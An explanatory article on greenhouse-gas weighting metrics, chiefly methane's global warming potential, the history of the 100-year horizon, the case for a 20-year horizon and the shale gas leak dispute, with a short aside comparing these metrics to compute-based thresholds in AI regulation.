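# Disputes over greenhouse-gas weighting metrics as a warning for AI risk weights

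## What a greenhouse-gas weight is and how it is calculated

Greenhouse gases trap heat that the Earth would otherwise send back to space, and they differ in how strongly they trap it and how long they stay in the air. Climate treaties cover several of these gases. To add them together, governments multiply the tonnes of each gas by a weight and express the result as an amount of carbon dioxide (CO2). Scientists call the rule that produces the weight an emission metric. The most disputed weight is the one for methane, which comes from sources such as cattle, rice fields, landfills and leaking gas wells. Scientists, farmers, gas companies and governments have argued about it for more than thirty years.

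If one tonne of methane and one tonne of CO2 are released on the same day, the methane initially traps about 120 times as much heat as the CO2, based on figures in the Sixth Assessment Report (2021) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. After 20 years, less than a fifth of the methane is left, compared with more than half of the CO2. After a century, the methane is almost gone, while roughly a third of the CO2 is still in the air and trapping heat. The ratio of heat trapped by the two gases starts above 100 and falls towards zero, so anyone who wants a single figure for how much worse methane is has to pick a moment or average over a period. For methane from fossil sources, the IPCC's averages are 82.5 over 20 years, 29.8 over 100 years and 10.0 over 500 years.

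### Why governments want a common unit

Countries negotiate on climate under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which calls for policies that cover all relevant sources of greenhouse gas. Its Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding targets, put CO2, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated gas into one basket. *Historical Overview and Background*, a talk Keith Shine gave at a UNFCCC event in 2014, describes a metric as an "exchange rate" between the gases in such a basket. Shine, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, led the relevant chapters of the first two IPCC assessments and called himself partly "to blame" for the weights that Kyoto used.

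An exchange rate between greenhouse gases lets a government set a single limit while countries and industries decide which gas is cheapest to cut. The IPCC's *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007) gives this flexibility as the main reason for having an exchange rate. Trading also depends on one, because a developer who captures methane can sell the result as carbon credits only if somebody has fixed how many tonnes of CO2 a tonne of methane is worth.

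The sum itself is simple:

CO2-equivalent = mass of the gas × weight of the gas

The UNFCCC's *Information on Global Warming Potentials* (2004) illustrates the calculation with the emissions of the European Community. In 1990 its members emitted 20.3 million tonnes of methane. At the weight then in force, 21, that came to 427 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about a tenth of the Community's total. By 2000 methane emissions had fallen by 4 million tonnes and CO2 emissions by 17 million. After weighting, the methane cut counted as 85 million tonnes, or 57% of the 148 million tonne reduction the Community could report. If the negotiators had chosen a weight of 62, the 20-year value in the IPCC's 2001 report, the same methane cut would have counted as 250 million tonnes, so the choice of weight largely determines how much of a reduction is credited to each gas.

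### A ratio of two integrals

The weight in that example is a global warming potential (GWP). Its calculation starts from a pulse emission, which is a fixed mass of gas, usually one kilogram, released in a single burst. The pulse causes radiative forcing, a change in the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it, measured in watts per square metre. Forcings from different gases can be added together because a watt per square metre has roughly the same effect on the climate whichever gas causes it, whereas a kilogram of methane and a kilogram of CO2 have very different effects.

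How much forcing a pulse of gas causes over the years depends on two properties of the gas: its radiative efficiency, which is the forcing from each unit of gas in the air, and its atmospheric lifetime. The IPCC's 2021 assessment puts methane's lifetime at 11.8 years, give or take 1.8. A methane pulse decays exponentially, so half is gone in about eight years and 37% is left after one lifetime. CO2 has no single lifetime, because oceans, plants and soils take it up through several processes that run at different speeds. *Evaluating Global Warming Potentials with historical temperature* (Tanaka, O'Neill and colleagues, 2009) instead uses a fitted curve, which leaves 53% of a CO2 pulse in the air after 20 years, 32% after 100 and 21% after 500.

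With these pieces the definition is short:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF of methane (t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ RF of CO2 (t) dt

H is the time horizon, the number of years over which the effect counts. RF(t) is the radiative forcing from a one-kilogram pulse t years after its release. It equals the radiative efficiency multiplied by the amount still in the air. The integral adds up that forcing from year 0 to year H. The top of the fraction is therefore all the energy that the methane traps up to the horizon, and the bottom is the same total for CO2. CO2's GWP is 1 by definition.

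The inputs that Tanaka and colleagues list, mostly from the IPCC's 2001 report, are enough to do the sum by hand. Molecule for molecule, methane traps about 24 times as much heat as CO2. A CO2 molecule weighs 44 units and a methane molecule 16, so a kilogram of methane holds 2.75 times as many molecules, which brings the ratio to 66. Adding a quarter for methane's side effects on other gases gives 82, the ratio on the day of release. The rest depends on how long each gas keeps going, and the easiest way to express that is in years at full starting strength. (A pulse that decays to nothing with a 12-year lifetime delivers, in total, 12 such years.)

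| Horizon | Methane, years at starting strength | CO2, years at starting strength | 82 × methane ÷ CO2 | IPCC value, 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 9.7 | 13.4 | 60 | 62 |
| 100 years | 12.0 | 45 | 22 | 23 |
| 500 years | 12.0 | 145 | 7 | 7 |

The small gaps come from rounding and simplified inputs. Between the 20-year and 100-year horizons, methane's total barely grows because most of the gas has already gone, while CO2's total more than triples. Methane's weight therefore falls almost entirely because CO2's total keeps growing, which is why disputes about methane are so often about how far into the future to count CO2.

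### Why methane's weight has moved

The IPCC has recalculated methane's GWP in every major assessment. Shine's talk repeats the 1995 values, which the Kyoto Protocol used in its first period. The 2001 row is from the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of that year. Offset Guide (2019), a reference site on carbon offsets, lists the 2007 and 2013 values.

| IPCC report | GWP20 | GWP100 | GWP500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
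| 1995 | 56 | 21 | 6.5 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | 7 |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 | not given |
| 2021, methane from fossil sources | 82.5 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| 2021, methane from other sources | 79.7 | 27.0 | 7.2 |

The largest jump came before the table begins. In 1992 methane's 100-year weight was 11, and a United Nations paper of the time listed its indirect effects only as "positive", with no number. As methane breaks down, it adds to ozone in the lower atmosphere and water vapour in the stratosphere, and both trap heat. The IPCC's 1994 calculation included these effects, which raised the weight to 24.5 although methane itself had not changed.

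Part of the later rise comes from CO2, which is the denominator of the fraction. The more CO2 the air already holds, the less heat each extra tonne traps. The UNFCCC paper gives CO2's radiative efficiency as 0.0192 watts per square metre for each part per million at the pre-industrial concentration, and as 0.0155 at the concentration of the 1990s. The IPCC's *Direct Global Warming Potentials* (2007) lowered the figure by a further 8.7%. Each reduction raises the weight of every other gas, so methane's weight rises as CO2 accumulates, even if methane itself traps no more heat.

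Methane's weight also changes when the science of methane is corrected. Between 2013 and 2021 the IPCC raised its estimate of the heat that methane traps directly, but it lowered its estimates of methane's lifetime, from 12.4 to 11.8 years, and of its indirect effects. On balance the weight fell slightly. The IPCC also fixed an old inconsistency in 2021. Any warming makes land and oceans release some CO2, which causes more warming. Calculations for CO2 had always included this feedback, but those for methane had mostly left it out, which biased the ratio. The 2021 values include it for both gases.

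Fossil methane and other methane have different values because of how the CO2 they produce is counted. Methane mostly turns into CO2 in the end. If the carbon came from a gas well, that CO2 is new to the atmosphere. If it came from grass eaten by a cow, the grass had recently taken it out of the atmosphere. A presenter at an IPCC workshop on emission metrics showed that the two values agree when people use them properly. Suppose a source emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon, 980 as CO2 and 20 in 26.7 tonnes of methane. An accountant who counts all 1,000 tonnes as CO2 should multiply the tonnes of methane by 27.0, and one who counts only the 980 should multiply them by 29.8. Both get a total of about 4,388 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

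Methane's 100-year weight rose by between 29% and 42% from 1995 to 2021. The 1995 value of 21 is still within the IPCC's uncertainty of plus or minus 11 around its 2021 value for fossil methane. Changing the time horizon from 100 years to 20 multiplies the weight by 2.8. Better measurement has been a minor source of disagreement compared with the choices people make before measuring, such as the time horizon.

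### The choices inside any metric

The IPCC's 2007 authors wrote the whole family of possible metrics as one expression, which in simplified form reads:

value of an emission = ∫ [impact with the extra gas (t) − impact without it (t)] × g(t) dt

Here g(t) is the importance that the user gives to year t. Shine's talk lists the decisions needed to fill in the terms: which effect to compare, whether the emission is a pulse or continues, what time horizon to use, and whether to take the value at the end or the total over the whole period, with or without a discount for later years.

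The GWP measures a gas's effect by its radiative forcing, an early link in the chain from emissions to concentrations, forcing, temperature, sea level and economic harm. People care about the later links, but each step toward them needs another model with its own errors. Fuglestvedt (2014) drew policy relevance and uncertainty as increasing together along the chain. The choice of link also changes the weights, and short-lived gases weigh more relative to CO2 when the effect is sea-level rise than when it is temperature.

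The GWP assumes that a gas is emitted in a single pulse, while most real sources emit year after year. Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, used a simple climate model to show the difference. They added 4 million tonnes of methane a year, about the United Kingdom's average since 1990, for 200 years. The methane concentration rose quickly and levelled off within a few decades, once removal had caught up with emission, and the temperature rise slowed sharply after that. They then ran the amount of CO2 that the 100-year GWP treats as equivalent. Its concentration, and the warming, kept rising for as long as the emissions lasted. Lynch and colleagues conclude that no scaled pulse of one gas can reproduce the warming path of the other. Their result comes from a model, but it follows directly from the two gases' lifetimes, and the IPCC's 2021 assessment reports the same contrast.

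The time horizon could be any number of years. Shine saw no compelling scientific argument for the 100 years that Kyoto's negotiators adopted. Tanaka and colleagues tested the choice against the past. They took a model fitted to the climate record since 1750, replaced the methane emissions of 1890 to 2000 with supposedly equivalent CO2, and compared the temperatures. With the 100-year weight, the modelled temperature in 2000 was 0.13°C too low, against a total warming of about 0.7°C. A 44-year horizon, which gives methane a weight of 39, fitted best. This result casts doubt on the claim that 100 years is the natural value, but it cannot establish a better one for the future, because methane emissions mostly grew over the period tested and a century of falling emissions would give a different answer.

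A metric can measure a gas's effect at the end of the chosen period or its total over the period, and the choice makes a large difference. The GWP adds up forcing over the whole period, so heat that methane trapped in year 5 still counts in full at year 100, even though much of it has since escaped to space. An end-point metric measures only how much warmer the emission makes the planet in the chosen year. The best known is the global temperature change potential (GTP), and the IPCC puts the 100-year GTP of fossil methane at 7.5, a quarter of its GWP. According to the IPCC, an end-point value can suit a goal of staying under a fixed temperature limit, while an accumulated value can suit a goal of reducing damage that depends on how long the warming lasts.

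The last decision is the choice of g(t), which the GWP sets to 1 for every year up to the horizon and 0 for every year after. GWP100 therefore counts harm in year 99 as much as harm tomorrow and ignores harm in year 101. Few people would defend that as a view of the future, but the 2007 authors point out that any replacement requires a value judgement, and there is no consensus on one. The 2021 assessment recommends no metric because the right one depends on the purpose of the comparison.

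Regulators of artificial intelligence face a similar problem with adding. Several AI rules count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and there are proposals to multiply such counts by a factor for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls training compute by far the most common metric for thresholds in existing AI policy, but a limited predictor of risk because it ignores how a model is distributed and adopted. A plain total of operations, like a plain total of tonnes, also hides differences in their effects. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an operation spent on training a model to reason can add far more capability than one spent on pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. There is little evidence so far for any particular set of weights.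 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on whether the usual methods of combining risks carry over to the most advanced AI systems.

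## The case for keeping the 100-year global warming potential

Governments that report under the climate convention use the 100-year global warming potential (GWP100) to add up their emissions of different greenhouse gases. Its defenders argue that governments need one agreed weight, that GWP100 has served this purpose since the 1990s, and that any replacement would have its own faults and switching would be a burden. They rarely claim that physics singles out 100 years. Critics often start with the choice of 100 years, because the negotiating papers give little reason for it.

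### How 100 years became the standard

The weights date from the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990. In its chapter *Radiative Forcing of Climate*, Shine, Derwent and colleagues wanted an index that would let policymakers compare a cut in one gas with a cut in another. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, already rated each chemical by its ozone depletion potential, and they proposed an index for warming on the same model, with CO2 as the reference gas. They warned that no method had general acceptance and that they had chosen a simple one "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept".

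The radiative forcing chapter of the IPCC's 1990 report gave reasons for both long and short time horizons. A horizon of 100 years or more might be appropriate for sea level, while a few decades might be better for near-term climate change, because continents warm quickly. The chapter therefore included weights for 20, 100 and 500 years (63, 21 and 9 for methane) and offered the three horizons as "candidates for discussion" with no special significance. Its opening summary lists weights for 20 and 500 years only. But its example of how to use the weights used 100 years, and calculated that CO2 would account for 61% of the combined effect of 1990's emissions and methane for 15%.

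Governments then had to agree on rules for their national reports. In December 1993 the secretariat of the climate negotiations told them that scientists considered the weights preliminary, but that policymakers would soon need agreed values that were simple to use. The secretariat's paper, *Methodologies to Calculate the Contributions of Different Gases to Climate Change* (United Nations, 1993), listed the time horizon as an open question, with 20, 50, 100 and 500 years among the options. The negotiating committee responded by asking the IPCC for weights over 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 years.

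In January 1995, the secretariat proposed the 100-year values in the United Nations' *Methodological Issues* (1995) without saying why it preferred them. Under its draft, countries "may" use them. Five weeks later, in the United Nations' *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1995), the chairs of the working group changed the wording so that any country using such weights "should" use the 100-year ones and could add another horizon.

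By the time governments met in Kyoto in December 1997, the 100-year horizon had been in the drafts for nearly three years. In a decision printed with the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* (1997), they "reaffirmed" the 100-year values from the IPCC's 1995 report and allowed other horizons "for information purposes only". Shine has wondered whether they simply chose the middle value. That would fit, since 100 is the middle of both the IPCC's three horizons and the five that the committee requested, but it remains a guess because neither the 1995 drafts nor the Kyoto decision gives a reason.

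Shine came to question how an approach meant to illustrate difficulties had ended up in a major piece of environmental legislation. In a 2009 editorial, he suggested that there had been an "inadvertent consensus" in which the IPCC and the policymakers each believed the other was content with the GWP, so neither pressed for a full assessment of alternatives. The editorial's opening appears in Beef Central's *Scientific papers highlighting problems with GWP100* (2024), a compilation by a cattle-industry news site. In his 2014 talk, Shine said the use of GWP100 was arguably an "accident of birth".

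The IPCC's reports support this account. By Shine's count, the first report gave GWPs for about 20 gases, and the next three for about 40, 90 and 100. The first three reports pursued no other metric, and the fourth, in 2007, discussed the GTP without giving values for it. The GWP was the only metric the IPCC had assessed when negotiators met at Kyoto, so it is hard to blame them for using it.

This history is a good answer to the claim that the 100-year horizon was chosen on scientific grounds, but it is a much weaker reason to change the horizon today. Railway gauges were often accidental too, and countries do not rebuild their tracks for that reason alone.

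### What a single stable weight makes possible

An agreed weight lets a country reduce whichever gas is cheapest to cut, and the secretariat's 1993 note lists other uses. Governments can work out the total effect of their measures and compare their efforts with those of other countries. Companies can compare technologies, such as methane and petrol as vehicle fuels.

All of this depends on the weight staying the same, because changing it after countries have promised percentage cuts changes what every promise requires. Kyoto's negotiators saw this problem, and Article 5.3 of the treaty applies any revised weight only to commitments that governments adopt afterwards. The European Community's figures, again from the UNFCCC, illustrate the problem. The Community had promised at Kyoto to bring its emissions 8% below their base-year level. With methane weighted at 21, its reported emissions fell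 by 3.5% between 1990 and 2000. With methane at 56, the 20-year value in the same IPCC report, and the other gases' weights unchanged, the same emissions would show a fall of 5.9%, and methane's share of the 1990 total would rise from 10% to 23%. The Community would have moved much closer to its target without any change in its actual emissions. A country whose methane had grown faster than its other gases would have moved further from its target.

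That is a strong argument for fixing a weight for the length of a commitment, but it does not show that governments should keep the same weight forever. For Kyoto's second period, they adopted newer IPCC values but kept the 100-year horizon.

GWP100 is also fairly easy to calculate, and using it takes one multiplication and no further scientific advice. *Global Warming Potentials*, a section of the IPCC's 2001 report, gives another reason for comparing forcings, which is that the comparison does not depend on any particular model of how the climate responds. A metric based on temperature needs estimates of how much the planet warms for a given forcing and how quickly the oceans absorb heat. Experts disagree about both, and dividing one gas's result by another's cancels only part of the disagreement.

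This advantage is limited because scientists still need a model of the carbon cycle to work out how much of a CO2 pulse stays in the air. In *Emission metrics for SLCFs*, a talk on short-lived climate forcers such as methane, Shine (2018) showed that the IPCC's estimate of the total forcing from a CO2 pulse over 100 years was 35% higher in its 1990 report than in its 2013 report. Such revisions change every GWP. Shine put the uncertainty in methane's GWP100 at ±40%. A temperature metric would carry this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty in the climate's response.

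Common weights also make national reports comparable. UNFCCC rules ask industrialised countries, and developing countries that report in CO2-equivalent, to use the same set of 100-year values. Countries also report the tonnes of each gas, in line with the secretariat's 1993 proposal that any weighted total should rest on a full inventory with the original figures. The weighting therefore destroys no information. Someone who prefers a 20-year horizon can recalculate the total from the tonnes, and a climate modeller can ignore CO2-equivalents altogether. The weights matter in practice for targets and trading, where a country can meet its obligation with quite different mixes of gases and receive the same credit for each.

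Another argument for keeping GWP100 is its record in climate policy. Despite his doubts about the metric, Shine concluded that it had enabled multi-gas climate policy and that people generally saw it as allowing a cost-effective approach, a belief economists have since tested against other metrics. Even *The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change*, which calls the metric unphysical and arbitrary, concedes that it "played a constructive role" in international agreements.

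It is less clear how much this proves. The Kyoto negotiators had no rival metric available, so there is no failed alternative to compare with the 100-year potential. The record shows that governments needed some weight and could accept this one. They might have accepted a 50-year weight just as readily if the IPCC had offered one in 1990.

The case for GWP100 is stronger as an argument against switching now. Companies, governments and carbon markets have built their accounts on it, and Shine expected any change in international agreements to be disruptive and meet resistance. Some reformers have designed their proposals with this in mind. *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential*, from the American environmental group Environmental Defense Fund, describes a plan by a team under the group's scientist Ilissa Ocko to report the 20-year figure beside the 100-year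 one. The plan keeps the GWP partly because people already know it.

### Why a value judgement still has limits

After its 2007 report, the IPCC sent the UNFCCC formal conclusions, which Shine reproduces in his talk. The IPCC described the GWP as well defined and still useful, though scientists had identified shortcomings. It said that nobody had designed the GWP for a particular policy goal, that another metric might be preferable for some goals, and that choosing any time horizon "involves value judgments in terms of future commitment". It added that research on alternatives would go better if scientists had timely information on what governments' goals might be. This fits Shine's idea that scientists and governments were each waiting for the other. The IPCC still recommended the GWP in 2007, but in 2013 it assessed both the GWP and the GTP and recommended neither.

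The choice of time horizon depends on a value judgement about which effects matter and when, but that doesn't make all horizons equally good. Once somebody has made that judgement, the physics rules out some horizons and favours others. The IPCC took this view as early as 1992, when it wrote that no single horizon was ideal for every use but that the choice "need not be totally arbitrary".

In 2001 the IPCC reported on studies that had checked GWPs against simple climate models. Methane's 100-year weight matched its effect on sea level far better than its effect on temperature at year 100. Someone who cares mostly about sea level therefore has a reason other than taste to prefer a 100-year horizon to a 20-year one. Very short and very long horizons are easy to reject. A one-year horizon would give methane a weight above 100 and ignore nearly all of CO2's effect. A horizon of several thousand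 years would give methane almost no weight, although it does most of its heating within the lifetime of people now alive. The horizons in between are open to dispute, and economists add that each one implies a discount rate, which people may also reject.

*Why using 20-year Global Warming Potentials (GWPs) for emission targets* (2017), a briefing by the climate policy institute Climate Analytics, makes the most direct argument that 100 years is a good time horizon. It treats 100 years as a compromise between long-lived gases such as CO2 and short-lived ones such as methane. Under a target that sets one limit for all gases, a country that cuts a tonne of methane may emit more CO2 and still meet the target. With the IPCC's 2013 values, it may emit 28 more tonnes of CO2 at the 100-year weight and 84 more at the 20-year weight. The methane would have disappeared soon anyway, but much of the extra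 CO2 will stay. The world is then cooler for a few decades and warmer for centuries, and the 20-year weight makes the later warming worse because it allows three times as much extra CO2.

Climate Analytics also doubts that the early cooling is as valuable as advocates of a 20-year weight believe. It estimates that extremely deep and early cuts in methane, without cuts in CO2, would reduce the rate of warming between 2030 and 2050 by 25% to 40%. CO2 cuts in line with staying below 2°C would reduce that rate by 50% or more, partly because less methane leaks when the world produces less coal, oil and gas.

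This argument assumes that governments cut one gas in place of another. If a country would cut its methane in addition to its CO2, a higher methane weight does no harm. Even if the assumption holds, it is a better argument against 20 years than for 100. The same reasoning would favour 200 or 500 years, and Climate Analytics considers even the weight that short-lived gases get at 100 years a problem. Both sides might tolerate 100 years as a compromise, which is useful in a treaty, but 80 or 150 years would also be compromises.

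### Equal on paper, unequal in temperature

The main technical objection to GWP100 is that two countries can make equal cuts in CO2-equivalent and have different effects on temperature. Shine illustrates this with an idealised example that Jan Fuglestvedt and colleagues published in 2003. They compared a cut in CO2 with three cuts in methane, each equal to the CO2 cut by GWP under one of the IPCC's time horizons, and plotted the temperature changes to 2475. The temperature changes were not equivalent.

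Under the IPCC's 1995 weights, a country matching a cut of 1,000 tonnes of CO2 must cut 18 tonnes of methane at the 20-year horizon, 48 tonnes at 100 years or 154 tonnes at 500 years. The largest figure is more than eight times the smallest, so these methane cuts cannot all have the same effect as the CO2 cut. None of them can match it for long, because methane stays in the atmosphere for a much shorter time than CO2. A country that chooses the methane cut gets more cooling early and less later, but its emissions accounts show no difference between the two.

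Scientists were already raising this kind of problem when the Kyoto Protocol was new. Writing about the treaty in 1998, Tom Wigley warned of "serious errors" when people apply GWPs to realistic scenarios, and cited work from 1993 (quoted in the Beef Central compilation). Shine thinks the mismatch is worst when methane emissions are constant or falling. He argues that the GWP may be reasonable while emissions rise but fails for a steady source, which adds little further warming. He called this arguably the greatest challenge to the GWP's integrity since 1990.

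Defenders can reply that the objection applies to every fixed weight. Lynch and colleagues found that no scaled pulse of one gas reproduces the warming path of the other, and that switching to a 20- or 500-year horizon does not help. The UN secretariat had warned in 1993 that a single number was unlikely to capture all the effects of different gases, and Shine agrees that the conventional metrics, including the GTP, share the problem. On this view, Fuglestvedt's example is an argument against using any exchange rate. Anyone who wants a single basket of gases has to accept some mismatch and can at most choose where it occurs.

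They can also reply that GWP100 does track temperature in certain respects. Shine notes that a GWP can be related to the eventual warming from emissions that continue at a steady rate, or to the warming from a single pulse added up over time. *New use of global warming potentials* summarises a study he worked on with Piers Forster and others, and was produced by SMURPHS, the British research project to which both belonged. It says that GWP100 in effect measures the relative impact of two gases on warming 20 to 40 years after their emission. This helps answer the complaint that GWP100 ignores the next few decades, but it also means that people who support GWP100 to protect the distant future are using a weight that reflects nearer-term warming than they think.

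The last reply is that a metric can only fail against a goal, and the Kyoto Protocol limited emissions without setting a temperature goal. Shine therefore thought in 2014 that it was hard to call GWP100 suitable or unsuitable for the protocol. This defence was fair at the time, but in 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which does set a temperature goal. By 2018 Shine judged GWP100 poorly suited to describing how constant or falling methane emissions affect temperature, and most plans for meeting the Paris goal require methane emissions to fall.

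## The case for counting methane over 20 years

People who want a 20-year weight for methane are mostly worried about the next few decades. A tonne of fossil methane counts as 82.5 tonnes of CO2 under GWP20 and 29.8 under GWP100. Supporters of GWP20 accept the arithmetic behind the lower figure but object that it hides how much methane warms the planet in the period today's governments are planning for.

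Supporters of the 20-year horizon also see methane cuts as the quickest way to slow warming. Because methane breaks down quickly, the amount in the air starts to fall soon after emissions do, whereas a cut in CO2 emissions only slows the build-up. According to *Focus on reducing methane pollution from all sources, not distractions over metrics*, a briefing from the American environmental group Clean Air Task Force, methane has caused about 0.5°C of the roughly 1.1°C of warming since 1900. New York State's climate law uses the 20-year horizon.

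Some supporters add that early warming is more dangerous than the same warming later because it could push the climate past a tipping point, such as a thaw of frozen ground that releases more methane. But the Clean Air Task Force expects temperatures to peak around 2060, and only about 6% of the methane released in 2026 will still be in the air by then. If the danger lies in the peak temperature, today's methane matters much less than GWP20 implies. The argument is stronger if the danger lies in how fast the planet warms, or in a threshold that it might cross in the next twenty years.

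### The shale gas dispute

The choice between 20 and 100 years became a public dispute in the debate over American shale gas. Companies extract this gas by hydraulic fracturing, forcing water into rock at high pressure so that the gas can escape. Burning gas releases much less CO2 than burning coal for the same heat, so many people saw it as a "bridge fuel" for the decades before low-carbon energy takes over. But natural gas is mostly methane, and any that leaks before it is burned warms the planet as methane rather than as CO2.

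In *Methane and the greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas from shale formations*, Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea (2011) added up the methane leaks at each stage. After a crew fractures a well, much of the water flows back to the surface over one or two weeks and brings methane with it. Using figures for four gas fields, they estimated that a well loses 1.6% of its lifetime production during this period, and another 0.33% when the crew drills out the plugs that separate sections of the well. A conventional well loses about 0.01% at this stage. They assumed that later leaks, from equipment, processing plants and pipelines, are the same for both kinds of gas. In total, they estimated losses of 3.6% to 7.9% of production for shale gas and 1.7% to 6.0% for conventional gas.

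Howarth and colleagues converted the methane to CO2-equivalent with weights of 105 over 20 years and 33 over 100 years. Both weights came from a 2009 modelling study that included methane's effect on aerosols (fine particles in the air), and both were higher than the IPCC's values at the time. Per unit of heat from burning, shale gas had a 20-year footprint at least 20% larger than coal's and perhaps more than twice as large. Over 100 years the two were similar, with estimates for shale gas ranging from 18% below deep-mined coal to 15% above surface-mined coal. They concluded that shale gas was a poor bridge fuel, but they did not want their result used to defend coal or oil.

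Critics replied in the same journal in 2012 and reached nearly the opposite result, that shale gas has half the footprint of coal, and perhaps only a third. Part of the disagreement was about leaks. They argued that several of the well figures were for gas that companies had captured and sold, and that nobody had shown that other companies let it escape. The highest figure, 3.2% for the Haynesville field in Louisiana, matched the output of finished wells, which a well still full of water could not reach. Without Haynesville, the average falls from 1.6% to 1.0% across the three remaining fields. The critics thought that a shale well loses about 0.2% at this stage, and that 0.9% to 2.2% was a reasonable range for total losses from well to customer.

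The original authors answered that the amount of gas captured is a fair guide to how much comes up, whatever companies then do with it. They cited an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that companies vented 85% of the gas from this stage. The critics had thought it implausible that a company would throw away gas worth up to a million dollars a well, but by the agency's figures, capturing it only roughly broke even at the prices of the time, and companies had more profitable uses for their money.

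Better measurements could settle this part of the dispute, but few existed in 2012. Howarth and colleagues had warned that many of their well figures came from workshop slides. Climate Central's *Natural Gas and Climate Change*, a review of the public studies, found so few measurements that the average American leak rate was nearly impossible to know with confidence.

The two sides disagreed about which years should count, so more measurements would not have settled the argument over the horizon. The critics used the same 100-year weight, 33, so the two sides largely agreed on the physics at that horizon. The critics rejected the 20-year horizon because it leaves out most of the time that CO2 spends in the air, and that long stay is the main drawback of burning coal. The original authors replied that both periods matter but that the early decades are critical because of tipping points.

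The two sides also disagreed about which uses of gas to consider. Americans use coal almost entirely to make electricity, so the critics compared power stations. They assumed that a modern gas plant turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity and an old coal plant 30%, which halves the footprint of gas relative to coal. Howarth and colleagues answered that only 30% of American gas goes to power stations and that most of it provides heat, where they knew of no such efficiency advantage. That is a fair reason to look beyond electricity, but gas used for heating rarely replaces coal in the United States, so oil is a better comparison for heating and transport. According to Howarth and colleagues' figures, shale gas has a footprint at least 50% larger than oil's over 20 years, and from about the same to 35% larger over 100 years.

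### The leak rate at which gas loses to coal

A short calculation shows how much of the dispute depends on the time horizon. Howarth and colleagues estimate that gas contains 15 grams of carbon per megajoule (MJ) of heat, which becomes 55 grams of CO2 when burned. Extracting and transporting the gas adds about 5 grams of CO2, for a total of 60. The 15 grams of carbon come from 20 grams of methane.

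They give coal's footprint only relative to shale gas, but it can be calculated from that comparison. At a leak rate of 7.9% and a methane weight of 33, shale gas comes to 60 + (0.079 × 20 × 33) = 112 grams of CO2-equivalent per MJ. They put this 15% above surface-mined coal, so coal comes to about 97 grams.

Suppose a modern gas plant is 60% efficient and a good coal plant is 37% efficient, as in the 2012 exchange. The weights are the IPCC's 2021 values for fossil methane.

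1. One MJ of electricity takes 1 ÷ 0.60 = 1.67 MJ of gas. This emits 1.67 × 60 = 100 grams of CO2 and burns 1.67 × 20 = 33.3 grams of methane.
2. The same electricity takes 1 ÷ 0.37 = 2.70 MJ of coal, which comes to 2.70 × 97 = 262 grams.
3. Gas therefore has a lead of 162 grams before any methane leaks.
4. Under GWP20, 162 ÷ 82.5 = 1.96 grams of leaked methane use up the lead. Under GWP100 it takes 162 ÷ 29.8 = 5.44 grams.
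5. As a share of all the gas produced, burned and leaked, these are 1.96 ÷ 35.3 = 5.6% and 5.44 ÷ 38.7 = 14%.

Gas-fired power loses its advantage over coal at a leak rate of about 5.6% under GWP20 and 14% under GWP100. The 5.6% figure is slightly too low because coal mines also leak some methane, which would count for more over 20 years. With the methane weight of 105 that Howarth and colleagues used, the threshold would be 4.4%.

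The efficiency of the power stations matters as well. Gas can leak 7.5% under GWP20, or 18% under GWP100, before it loses its climate advantage over an old coal plant with an efficiency of 30%. A gas plant at 50% can leak only 3.1% or 8% when compared with the most advanced coal plant, at 43%. When people burn both fuels for heat alone, the limits are 2.2% and 5.8%.

The same inputs give the footprint of gas as a percentage of coal's, at the critics' upper estimate of the leak rate (2.2%) and at both ends of the range in Howarth and colleagues:

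| Use and horizon | 2.2% leaks | 3.6% leaks | 7.9% leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity, 100 years | 47 | 52 | 71 |
| Electricity, 20 years | 62 | 77 | 128 |
| Heat, 100 years | 76 | 85 | 115 |
| Heat, 20 years | 100 | 125 | 208 |

For electricity, gas does worse than coal only at the highest leak rate, 7.9%, over 20 years. Someone who believes that leaks are around 2% can still prefer gas over the 20-year horizon, and someone who insists on 100 years can prefer it even at 7.9%. For heat over 100 years, the answer depends on the leak rate, so measuring leaks would settle it. For heat over 20 years, gas does no better than coal at any of the three leak rates.

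The horizon also matters more when the leaks are larger. Moving from 100 years to 20 raises the footprint of gas by about a third at a leak rate of 2.2% and by about four-fifths at 7.9%. This helps explain why the two sides of the shale gas dispute struggled to settle one question at a time. The critics thought the leaks were small, so they could treat the horizon as secondary, but for the original authors it made the difference between a mediocre fuel and a very bad one.

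### Comparing fuels at every horizon

An analyst can compare two technologies over every time horizon and show the result as a curve, instead of choosing 20 or 100 years. *Greater focus needed on methane leakage from natural gas infrastructure*, published in 2012, proposed this under the name "technology warming potential". The method estimates all the greenhouse gases from producing, transporting and using the fuel for two technologies that do the same job, such as a gas plant and a coal plant. For each year after the start, it divides the total radiative forcing that one technology has caused so far by the total for the other. If the ratio of gas to coal is above 1, gas has trapped more heat up to that year.

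For the power stations in the calculation above, such a curve shows when the choice of horizon matters. On the day of release, when methane traps about 120 times as much heat as CO2, gas is worse than coal only if more than 3.9% of it leaks. The limit rises to 5.6% over 20 years, 14% over 100 and 33% over 500. At the lowest leak rate in Howarth and colleagues, 3.6%, gas-fired power is therefore better than this coal plant at every horizon. At their highest, 7.9%, gas is worse until the horizon reaches roughly 40 years, where methane's weight is about 57, and better after that. The 40-year figure is calculated from the CO2 decay curve that Tanaka and colleagues list, with the result scaled to the IPCC's 2021 values.

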